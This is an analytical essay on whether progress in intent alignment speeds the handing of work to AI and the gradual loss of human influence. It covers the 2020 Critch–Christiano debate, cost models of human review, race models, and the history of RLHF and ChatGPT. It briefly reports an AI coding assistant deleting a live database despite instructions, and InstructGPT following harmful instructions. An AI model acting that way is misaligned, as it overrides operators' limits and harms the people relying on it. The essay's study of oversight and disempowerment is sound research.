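# Whether progress on intent alignment speeds delegation to AI and structural risk

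## What the worry is, and the view against it

Intent alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its user or operator means it to. Improving it is one of the main aims of AI safety research, since a capable system that pursued something else could do great damage. Some writers worry that as alignment improves, people will trust AI systems more and hand them more work. If companies and governments hand over enough of it, the public could lose its influence over the institutions it lives under, even if no AI disobeys. Other writers answer that companies and governments will hand the work over anyway, and that badly aligned AI would do more harm in those positions than well aligned AI.

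The insurer Allianz offers a small example of what the two sides disagree about. In Australia, it uses AI to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Seven AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks using other software) do work such as checking the policy and looking for signs of fraud, and a person then makes the final decision on the payout, Insurance News reports. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a sample claim that takes less than five minutes from filing to that final human review. The company delegates more in German pet insurance. Software alone processed 49.7% of claims there in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and staff see the cases the system is uncertain about.

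These are two products in two countries, so they don't show a change over time, and an insurer may keep a reviewer for legal reasons or to reassure customers as well as to catch mistakes. But it is easy to imagine a firm moving from one arrangement to the other. It would have a person check every claim while it doubted its AI, then only the unusual ones once errors were rare enough, and it would no longer need most of its reviewers.

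### Alignment, capability and reliability

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system. The less a person reviews the result, the greater the delegation. By this measure, Allianz delegates more in Germany than in Australia, although AI prepares the decision in both countries.

A system's reliability is how rarely it fails at its task, whatever the cause. An AI agent that handles insurance claims may misread a policy because it lacks skill, or it may read the policy correctly and still approve a bad claim because its training rewarded approvals. More capability would fix the first problem, but the second requires better intent alignment. The insurer sees a wrong payout in both cases, so when errors fall, it can't easily tell whether capability research or alignment research was responsible. Anyone who later tries to work out which of the two led the firm to dismiss its reviewers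 will have the same difficulty.

Real failures are often just as ambiguous. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The paper treats this as a reliability failure. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the assistant misunderstood the instructions or understood them and went ahead anyway.

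Structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives and institutions, as opposed to one system's malfunction or one person's misuse. Suppose every insurer replaces its claims staff with software because its rivals have, and after ten years nobody in the industry can tell whether the software treats customers fairly. This could happen without any program malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. Gradual disempowerment is the same kind of harm across a whole society, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the people these depend on.

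### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors set out the argument in January 2025. Their 2025 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, contrasts their scenario with the more familiar one of a sudden AI takeover. Theirs doesn't require an abrupt jump in capability or AI systems that seek power together.

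*Gradual Disempowerment* begins with the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees they will. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying to, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls the cultural version of this point one of the paper's best. It describes cultural evolution as confined, so far, to ways of life that keep people economically productive and therefore alive. Once AI makes human labour obsolete, that limit no longer applies.

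The next step is competition. If AI does a job better or more cheaply than a person, Kulveit and colleagues expect those who switch to it to displace those who refuse. They apply this to labour markets, government, art and companionship. Each replacement may be sensible for the one who makes it, but together they remove the dependence on people that kept institutions responsive to them. In their example, a state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation.

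Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one system weakens people's influence in the others, so people may struggle to stop the process even if they notice it and try to, for instance by voting for laws that protect jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier and increases those companies' profits again. AI could meanwhile give states more sway over culture and make it harder for people to organise against the process. Kulveit and colleagues think the process would end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes resources that people would no longer control.

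All of this is reasoning about incentives, and its weakest point is probably the assumption that people would fail to stop the drift even with capable AI on their side, which several critics reject. The paper claims only that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", which leaves open whether those methods help or make no difference. Andrew Critch, in 2020, and later Wei Dai made the further claim that alignment work speeds up the process. Critch's argument concerns when companies deploy AI, and Dai's concerns which safety problems company leaders can see.

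### Three links

The further claim is a chain, and it helps to write the links out.

1. Alignment research raises reliability.
2. Higher reliability raises delegation.
3. Delegation lowers human influence in ways that are hard to reverse.

If any link fails, alignment research doesn't speed up disempowerment by this route. Disempowerment could still happen, since capability research also makes systems more reliable, or at least more useful, and competition pushes people to delegate to them.

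Alignment research seems almost by definition to raise reliability, because a system that tries to do what its user means has one less way to fail, but how much it contributes is less clear. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy, along four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small disturbances, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how bad its failures are. On one of their measures of repeatability, an agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its results are just as predictable. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that accuracy improved much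 more than reliability, which improved only a little.

Capability alone doesn't seem to make agents reliable, so alignment research could still matter. The study doesn't show that it does, because value alignment was outside its scope. Professional agent developers also get reliability mostly from sources other than alignment research. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. They concluded that teams make agents dependable through the design of the surrounding system, for example by giving an agent read-only access or a fixed sequence of steps, and not through advances in the model.

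People also disagree about how far alignment has come. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress. The article, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

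The argument that reliability leads to delegation assumes a deployment bar, the level of reliability above which a deployer puts a system to use. Deployers act on the reliability they perceive, so a system can clear the bar through a good reputation as well as through good performance. When Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it named Anthropic's focus on AI safety among the principles the two companies share. This suggests that safety work helps to sell AI to a cautious customer, though a press release is weak evidence of why a company buys anything.

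The survey by Pan and colleagues is better evidence, and it supports both sides. Practitioners named reliability as their main difficulty. In 68% of the deployed systems an agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% of teams rely on people to check the output. Interviewed teams said that they limit autonomy on purpose. We would expect this if unreliability limits delegation, and it implies that teams would give better systems more autonomy. But all 86 systems were already in production or on trial. Organisations with doubts about the AI still used it and changed how closely people watched it. Pan and colleagues think human review could last as a deliberate design choice, not just as a stopgap until the models improve. Their sample leans towards their own professional contacts, and the percentages have probably changed since, because the models of 2025 are some way behind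 those of late 2026.

Meta is an example of a company replacing human review with automation. Until recently, people carried out nearly all of its checks on whether a new feature might violate privacy or harm minors. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. That October, Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk team. Its chief privacy officer told staff that the company was moving to "a more consistent and automated process" and mentioned accuracy among the gains, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). A manager announcing layoffs has reason to praise the replacement, so this doesn't prove that reliability drove the decision, and the motive may have been cost.

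Those reviewers also matter to the last link, from delegation to lost influence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* notes that they belonged to an organisation that had rebuilt Meta's privacy programme, partly to uphold a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. In a small way, they helped a public body get its wishes carried out inside a private company.

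People delegate all the time and usually keep the power to change their minds, so the decisive question about disempowerment is whether they could regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets that test. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a society might come to meet it. Every time an institution bypasses human judgment, its people get less practice at judging, which makes the next bypass look more reasonable. Eventually, citizens still vote and officials still hold formal authority, but nobody has the expertise to contest the AI's decisions.

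Delegating more to AI could also increase people's influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, expects strong pressure to replace human decision-making with AI, and relies on the law to protect whatever commitments a society makes to keep people involved. But it also imagines AI representatives that argue for each citizen in public deliberation, which could narrow the gap between what people want and what legislators enact.

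### Deployed regardless

The opposing view is that companies and governments will deploy AI because it is cheap and their rivals have it, whatever its error rate, so reliability makes little difference to delegation. On this view, if AI is going to fill these positions anyway, an unreliable system will do more damage there than a reliable one, so alignment research is a plain improvement.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the first part in economic terms, predicting that "unverified deployment becomes privately rational" as firms try to scale up. The word "privately" matters because a deployer keeps the savings from dropping human review, while some of the cost of a failure may fall on customers or the public. The larger the share of the cost that falls on others, the less reason the deployer has to wait for a better system. The paper also expects the expertise people need to check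 AI to erode as they do less of the work, which is close to the worry that delegation will be hard to undo.

Whether making an AI more reliable reduces the harm from its errors can depend on whether the firm using it would have cut human review anyway. Suppose a hypothetical insurer's AI decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers catch nine in ten of the errors before they take effect, so 5 get through. Alignment research then cuts the errors from 50 to 10. If the insurer responds by dismissing its reviewers, all 10 get through, twice as many as before. But if the insurer would have dismissed the reviewers anyway to save money, 50 errors a day would have got through without the research, and only 10 do with it.

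The worry is about more than errors. If the AI made no mistakes, the opponents would find little to object to in that office, but the worriers would point out that the people who knew how to judge an insurance claim are gone, and that customers now depend on a process that nobody outside it can effectively challenge. The opponents can reply that those people would have gone regardless, but then the claim about deployment must also be true of governments and armies, not just insurers.

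Most of the cases below concern the link from reliability to delegation, because the two views disagree about it. The 2020 dispute over reliability research covers the theory. Training from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, is a test of whether alignment research raises reliability, and whether wider release followed. The record of how much programmers let coding agents do without approval shows whether people review less as they come to trust a system. Cruise's driverless taxis and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, are tests of whether people delegate less after automation fails. OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 provide the same test at a frontier developer, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon extends it to a military customer. The debate over whether people with obedient AI can keep their influence covers the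 link from delegation to lost influence.

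## The 2020 dispute over whether reliability research only brings deployment forward

Whether alignment research helped or harmed the insurer's customers depended on what the insurer would have done without it. Alignment researchers argued over much the same question in November 2020, when AI researcher Critch (2020) posted *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* on the AI Alignment Forum. The post scored ten areas of AI research by how much new work in them would help with existential safety, meaning preventing AI from posing risks as bad as human extinction, or worse.

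He gave his lowest score, 1/10, to out-of-distribution robustness and to preference learning. Research on out-of-distribution robustness studies how to keep an AI system working in situations its training didn't cover, such as those it meets outside the laboratory. Preference learning teaches a machine what people want in a form that it can act on. Both make AI more reliable, and preference learning is close to the centre of intent alignment.

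Critch's main reason was commercial. A company can't sell a product that breaks whenever its surroundings change, so he expected industry to pay for robustness research whatever anyone else did. He also expected companies to use the results mostly to release more AI sooner. He thought the most likely use of preference learning was to model consumers just well enough to make products they want and advertisements they click on. He expected alignment research in general to likewise hasten the release of powerful systems, "shortening society's headway for establishing international treaties" on AI. The harm he had in mind was the loss of time to agree on rules. If governments need ten years to do so and the systems arrive in eight, it matters little how well the systems obey their users.

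Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and accountability scored highest, at 8/10. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, scored 7/10. Critch valued these areas because they prepare for what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to do things like make AI fair or keep it from causing a catastrophe. A company can more easily dismiss such a demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away than if it is one year away, so developing the technique early makes the demand harder to refuse. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Critch about a longer paper he wrote with David Krueger. In that interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he also discussed which alignment problems industry would solve by itself.

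### Deployment day

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and co-author of a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences, thought Critch's ranking seemed to rest on an unstated assumption that companies release a technology as soon as its reliability reaches some level X. In that case, its reliability on release will be X whatever researchers do. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If they release a system when its reliability and speed add up to some total, for example, reliability research would make the released system more reliable and somewhat slower.

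Whether reliability research only brings deployment forward depends on how a company decides when to release a system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system gains one point of reliability and one point of speed each year. A company that waits for five points of reliability will release it after five years. If research raises the growth in reliability to 1.5 points a year, the company will release it after three years and four months, still with five points of reliability. If the company instead waits for a combined reliability and speed score of ten, the research brings the release forward from five years to four and raises the system's reliability at release from five points to six.

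So research brings the release forward under both rules. Christiano's rule gives a smaller shift and a more reliable product.

Critch replied that he was "more or less" assuming this, because he thought reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that it can be treated as roughly the only factor. In his view, progress on robustness therefore "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time" and doesn't make systems more reliable on the day of release. He added that he didn't want anyone to fear the research for this reason. He considered it educational for the people who do it but of little direct value to humanity's long-term fate.

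This is milder than the claim that alignment research speeds up disempowerment. The passage about treaties comes closer to that claim, but moving a release "a bit earlier" would take away much of society's progress only if the treaties were nearly ready or if many small shifts added up.

Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data on how companies decide when to deploy. The teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed five years later hadn't simply waited for X. Companies also choose how closely to monitor a system, and neither of the 2020 rules includes that choice.

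### What Christiano and Shah thought the ranking missed

Christiano's other objection applied regardless of when AI systems are released. He wrote that it seems plausible that AI systems will end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Developers are less likely to produce such systems if they can better control what their systems try to do. Christiano couldn't tell which part of this Critch rejected. Critch might believe that developers will get that control anyway, or that they won't deploy AI until they have it.

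In a later exchange with Critch, Christiano said that easier alignment makes it more likely that most deployed systems across the market are aligned, and that it reduces the competitive advantage of misaligned ones. If a company has to spend a lot or accept a weaker product to get an aligned system, a rival that skips alignment can offer a cheaper or better product. As alignment gets easier, the rival gains less by skipping it.

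All this matters only if companies would otherwise release misaligned systems. Critch assumed they would wait, because a system that does what nobody wants isn't reliable enough to sell. A commenter called Nisan doubted that the market's standard is high enough to make them wait, because Nisan thought that products could pass a company's internal review and not immediately trigger lawsuits, yet still not be aligned enough to avoid ending the world.

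Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that preference learning passes Critch's own test. He expected that most governance demands would require companies to give their systems some loosely worded property, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, engineers have to work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does in new situations. Much of preference learning is about the training step, and the last step is out-of-distribution robustness. Shah expected this to work within a decade for demands such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

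If Shah is right, the reliability level X can rise. Once researchers have shown that companies can meet a higher standard, a regulator can insist on it, and the research then makes systems more reliable at release even if every company does only the minimum. But someone has to raise the standard, and Critch worried that faster releases leave governments less time to do so.

Shah may have been closer to Critch on incentives than the scores suggest. He put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at only about 10% if nobody worked on it for the sake of the long-term future, mainly because he thought companies already had strong reasons to get alignment right. The two differed more on governance, where Shah was much more optimistic that society's default arrangements would cope. Critch thought existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual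 systems being misaligned with their users or creators, and he found "structural risk" a helpful name for those problems. Someone with that view would expect less benefit from more reliable systems, even if Christiano is right about how companies choose a release date.

In a later post, written after the release of GPT-4, Critch argued that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. He wrote that alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines", because once companies can make AI do what people want, they almost immediately use that ability to ship products and build better tools for their own developers. An obedient coding assistant will help its user build an unsafe AI if the user asks for one. He also argued that interpretability, which he had rated 8/10 in 2020, can help developers build their next models faster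 by giving them a better understanding of their current ones.

He didn't conclude that researchers should stop. He noted that AI arriving sooner can even be safer, for instance if a long delay would let computing power build up until a new system could suddenly exploit it. He was also happy with how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public, because it helped people understand where AI was heading. He advised researchers to form an explicit picture of how companies and governments will use a result before assuming that it helps, but admitted that he had no general method for doing this.

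### A worked model of delegation

One way to follow that advice is to list what a deployer pays for each method of doing a task, as in the invented example below.

A person does a task for 100. An AI does it for 2, but fails some share *p* of the time. The firm can pay a reviewer 30 to check the AI's work, and the reviewer misses 10% of the failures. A failure that no reviewer catches before it has effect is an escaped failure, and each one costs the firm 2,000. To keep things simple, the person never fails and it costs nothing to fix a failure that the reviewer catches. The cost per task is then:

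- person: 100
- reviewed AI: 2 + 30 + (0.1 × *p* × 2,000)
- unreviewed AI: 2 + (*p* × 2,000)

When the AI fails on 10% of tasks, a task costs the firm 100 if a person does it, 52 if the AI does it with a reviewer, and 202 if the AI does it without one, so the firm uses the AI and keeps the reviewer. Alignment research then cuts the failure rate to 1%. The cost falls to 34 with review and 22 without, so the firm drops the reviewer. Before the research, the reviewer missed one in ten failures, so 1% of tasks failed undetected. Afterwards, 1% of tasks still fail undetected, because nobody checks the work. The firm saves 30 per task, but its customers are no safer. Critch's claim about deployment day is similar, in that the gain in reliability leads to earlier release instead of fewer failures.

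The firm drops its reviewer when a review costs more than it saves. A review saves 0.9 × *p* × 2,000 on average and costs 30, so the two are equal at

*p* = 30 / (0.9 × 2,000) ≈ 1.7%.

This is the standard AI must meet before the firm will deploy it without a reviewer. The standard is much lower for AI with a reviewer, which beats the person at any failure rate below 34%. That might be why Pan and colleagues found so many imperfect agents in production.

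Now suppose that the firm bears only a tenth of the cost of a failure, or 200. The other 1,800 is an external cost, borne by people other than the deployer, such as customers who never find out why they lost money. The firm now drops the reviewer at any failure rate below 30 / (0.9 × 200), or about 17%. At a failure rate of 10%, unreviewed AI costs the firm 22 and reviewed AI costs it 34, so the firm has already dropped the reviewer before the research begins. When the research cuts the failure rate to 1%, escaped failures fall from 10% of tasks to 1% without any reviewer losing a job as a result.

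| AI's failure rate | Firm's choice if it bears 2,000 per failure | Escaped failures | Firm's choice if it bears 200 per failure | Escaped failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | person | none | reviewed AI | 4% |
| 10% | reviewed AI | 1% | unreviewed AI | 10% |
| 2% | reviewed AI | 0.2% | unreviewed AI | 2% |
| 1% | unreviewed AI | 1% | unreviewed AI | 1% |
| 0.1% | unreviewed AI | 0.1% | unreviewed AI | 0.1% |

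People who worry that alignment research speeds up delegation are describing the firm that bears 2,000, while people who think companies will deploy AI regardless are describing the firm that bears 200. The same formula covers both firms. They start from different places, but at a failure rate of 1% both have AI working alone.

The table also shows that escaped failures don't fall steadily as the AI improves. For the firm that bears 2,000, they drop to 0.2% of tasks with the reviewer, jump to 1% when the reviewer leaves, and fall to 0.1% only after the AI improves another tenfold. The example has the same rate of escaped failures at AI failure rates of 10% and 1% because of the numbers chosen. If the AI's failure rate had instead improved from 2% to 1%, the people who suffer from the failures would have faced five times as many.

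If we add up everyone's costs, the research saves society 30 per task in the firm that bears the full cost (from 52 to 22) and 180 per task in the firm that bears a tenth (from 202 to 22). But this sum leaves out the central concern of gradual disempowerment. Suppose that having a person in the process is worth some amount *v* per task to the public, because people then keep the skill to judge the work and the standing to object to it. In the firm that bears the full cost, the research does net harm if *v* is more than 30. In the other firm, *v* doesn't affect the value of the research, because there would be no person in the process even without it. Estimating *v* would take a very different kind of study, and much of the disagreement about disempowerment is about how large *v* is.

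The research can also do net harm without any *v*, if the firm bears only part of the cost of a failure and the improvement leads it to drop the reviewer. If the firm bears half the cost, or 1,000, its bar for dropping the reviewer is a failure rate of 3.3%. At a failure rate of 4%, it keeps the reviewer, and the total cost to everyone is 40 per task. At 3%, it drops the reviewer and saves 3 per task, but the total cost rises to 62. The total cost doesn't fall below 40 until the failure rate is below 1.9%. This can't happen with a firm that bears the full cost, because it drops the reviewer only when that lowers the total cost.

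### Deployers who misjudge the risk

A firm that underestimates how often its AI fails makes the same choice as one that can pass the cost on. If the firm that bears the full 2,000 cost of a failure believes the failure rate is a tenth of its true value, it mistakes a 10% failure rate for 1%. It then calculates that unreviewed AI costs 22 and reviewed AI costs 34, so it dismisses the reviewer. The firm with the external cost arrives at the same figures, and the research helps in both cases for the same reason.

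Unlike a firm that imposes an external cost, the mistaken firm pays for its own error. It actually pays 202 per task, and if it handles thousands of tasks a month, it should soon notice and bring the reviewer back. An external cost never appears in the firm's accounts, so the firm learns nothing from it.

Rare failures are harder to learn from. A firm might go years without seeing one that happens once in a million tasks, even if it would be ruinous. Research that removes the common, visible failures can make the firm confident enough to deploy the system while the rare failure remains. How bad this is depends on whether AI failures form a smooth range from small to large. If they do, fixing the small ones probably helps with the large ones, and near misses give some warning. If a system instead behaves well until it reaches some new level of skill and then fails in a new way, its good record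 could mislead the people deploying it. Wei Dai's argument about the problems that leaders can and can't see starts from a similar worry.

The formula suggests that a deployer might keep a reviewer if reviews were cheaper, if reviewers caught more errors, or if the deployer bore a larger share of the loss. There is some evidence that people respond to the first and last of these. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with checking an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. Competition makes firms more likely to drop the reviewer. If a firm loses 20 in business to a faster rival on every task it stops to review, each review effectively costs 50, and a firm that bears the full 2,000 loss drops the reviewer at 2.8% instead of 1.7%.

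### Published models of checking

The invented firm reviews everything or nothing, because its costs rise in a straight line. Real firms often review a sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a model in which an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review. A review costs *c*, an unreviewed action does expected harm *h*, and the harm grows as *a* rises, because unreviewed mistakes feed into later unreviewed actions. If *β* measures how fast the mistakes spread, and *h* is below *c*, the cheapest share is

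*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*),

up to a maximum of 1. In the worked case, where the harm of an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best share is 0.78, so people review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual and rests on no data.

As the agent gets safer, *h* falls and review declines quickly, though not all at once. With the *β* implied by the worked case (about 1.28), a fall in *h* from 33% to 28% of the cost of a review is enough for the deployer to stop reviewing altogether. The formula also implies that the total harm from unreviewed actions rises over that range, from 0.52 to 0.64 of the cost of a review per action. This happens even though each action is safer, because people check fewer actions and mistakes spread further. The deployer is still better off because it spends less on reviewers.

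In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analysed almost the same choice as the invented firm's, but made by an employee. The employee can do a task by hand, have an AI do it and check the result, or have an AI do it without checking. Checking takes the employee effort, while the employer cares mostly about whether the task succeeds. Huang and colleagues found sharp transitions between these options, where a tiny difference in how well an employee can spot errors leads to very different behaviour. They also found that a better AI can make some employees less valuable to their employer because they rationally stop checking, even though nobody in the model is lazy or overconfident.

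In Huang and colleagues' model, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's failure rate, so below some rate checking isn't worth the effort. With the default values from their plots, an employee with an efficiency of 0.5 and a checking ability of 1 stops checking when the failure rate drops below about 6%, while the employer would want some checking to continue until the rate reached 0.8%. (These two thresholds follow from their equations but don't appear in the paper.) Between those two rates, the employer is like a customer who bears someone else's external cost. So even a company that is fully liable for its AI's failures may act as if it weren't, if the people who are supposed to check the AI don't share the liability.

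### Risk compensation in technology races

In all of these models, people take more risk as the technology gets safer, which economists and political scientists call risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard, where people take more risk because the harm falls on someone else. The firm that drops its reviewer when its AI improves illustrates risk compensation, and the external cost in the second version of the example creates moral hazard.

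*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models risk compensation between rival states. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, and either could cause a disaster that harms both. They learn more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If there is a disaster, both get −1. Since *e* is less than 1, each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

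Stafford and colleagues worked through a case with fairly low enmity (*e* = 0.3), in which one state has a lead. If the most powerful version causes a disaster less than about 17% of the time, both states always use it. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, there is an outcome in which the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, there is a still safer outcome in which the leader holds back too, and the states use only the weaker version if they draw level. If engineers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from just above 20% to just below 17%, both states use it, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Further safety improvements then lower the risk of disaster, because the states are already using the most powerful version and can't respond by taking a bigger risk.

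In the model, safety work backfires only if the states aren't yet using the riskiest version and an improvement tempts them to use it. This is less likely between bitter rivals, who will use a dangerous version anyway. Their position is much like that of the firm that bears a tenth of the cost, and more safety benefits everyone around them. Stafford and colleagues also assumed that the disaster is worse for each state than losing, so the model doesn't cover a government that sees defeat as equally bad. They looked at the least dangerous outcome that the two states could settle on, so real states that failed to coordinate might do worse.

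Other race models also give conditional answers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever only if that risk is low, which suggests that making AI safer could keep a race going. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines what happens when AI developers can get inputs such as computing power more cheaply. Safety can then rise or fall, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power. Alignment research isn't quite the same kind of input, but developers can likewise use its gains to build safer systems or faster ones.

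These models all describe what rational players would do, and people might behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with human participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in a race where the unsafe option was faster. The experimenters varied the maximum risk to see whether people responded mainly to the risk, their own appetite for risk, or their position in the race. They concluded that falling behind drives people to choose the unsafe option. This fits better with the view that companies will deploy AI whether or not it is reliable, since a company that gambles because its rival is ahead may well do so however reliable its own AI is. But an idealised game is only modest evidence about companies, because they also have lawyers and insurers who slow them down and investors who press them to move faster.

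## Training from human feedback and the release of ChatGPT

In January 2022, fourteen months after Critch gave preference learning his lowest score, OpenAI put a form of it into a product. The company was selling access to its language model GPT-3, and it made InstructGPT, a version retrained with this method, the default for customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, followed that November.

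GPT-3 needed retraining because it had learned to predict the next word in internet text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it may go on to the theory of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a web page. InstructGPT answers that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back so everyone could see them.

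### How the training works

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 in three steps.

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give each answer a score that predicts how much people would like it.
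3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training adjusts the language model so that its scores go up.

About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking. The three steps used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave the reward model between 6 and 36 pairs to learn from. If *d* is the difference between the scores of two answers, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is

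1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

A difference of 0 means the two are equally likely to win, and a difference of 2 means the higher-scoring one wins about 88% of the time. Once the reward model is trained, the third step needs no people.

The reward model is only an imperfect copy of the contractors' taste, so a language model that chased its score without limit could end up writing odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the language model was trying to maximise

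*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)),

where *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability that the language model now gives the answer, and *π*₀ is the probability that it would have given it after the first step. The larger *β* is, the more it costs the model to drift away from what it learned by imitation.

### What the InstructGPT study found

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues compared models with 175 billion parameters each, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given carefully chosen examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT's answers contained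 made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

This is unusually good evidence that alignment research improves reliability. A model's skill is usually hard to separate from its obedience, but here both models started from the same GPT-3. The large model's final training run used 60 units of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, and OpenAI described the process as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had. Most of the gain must therefore have come from getting the model to use its skills for what the user wanted.

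InstructGPT was still far from reliable. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also followed harmful instructions, which its makers didn't like. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but much more when the prompt asked for toxicity.

Ouyang and colleagues judged that, for the tasks their customers cared about, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They also worried about an "alignment tax", their term for any loss of performance that comes with alignment, because companies might not adopt a technique that made their models worse. RLHF did make GPT-3 worse at some standard language tests, but they removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. Christiano had argued in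 2020 that cheap alignment makes misaligned products less competitive. RLHF is a fair example of this, and also of what Critch expected, since when a technique costs little and pleases customers, companies will use it to sell more AI.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and let anyone use it for free. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, the company used the same methods as for InstructGPT but added conversations in which its trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. The underlying model was also newer, a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished its main training in early 2022.

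Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, and said they couldn't recall a consumer internet application growing faster. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had more than 800 million weekly users.

RLHF can't explain all of that growth. Since January 2021, customers had been able to use a version of InstructGPT trained only on written demonstrations, and InstructGPT had been OpenAI's default for ten months before ChatGPT came out. Neither drew nearly as much public attention. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, made it easy to try, and released it when few people knew how good language models had become. He also pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and kept it for research, with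 almost no publicity. How fast the public adopted the technology depended a lot on OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT for free.

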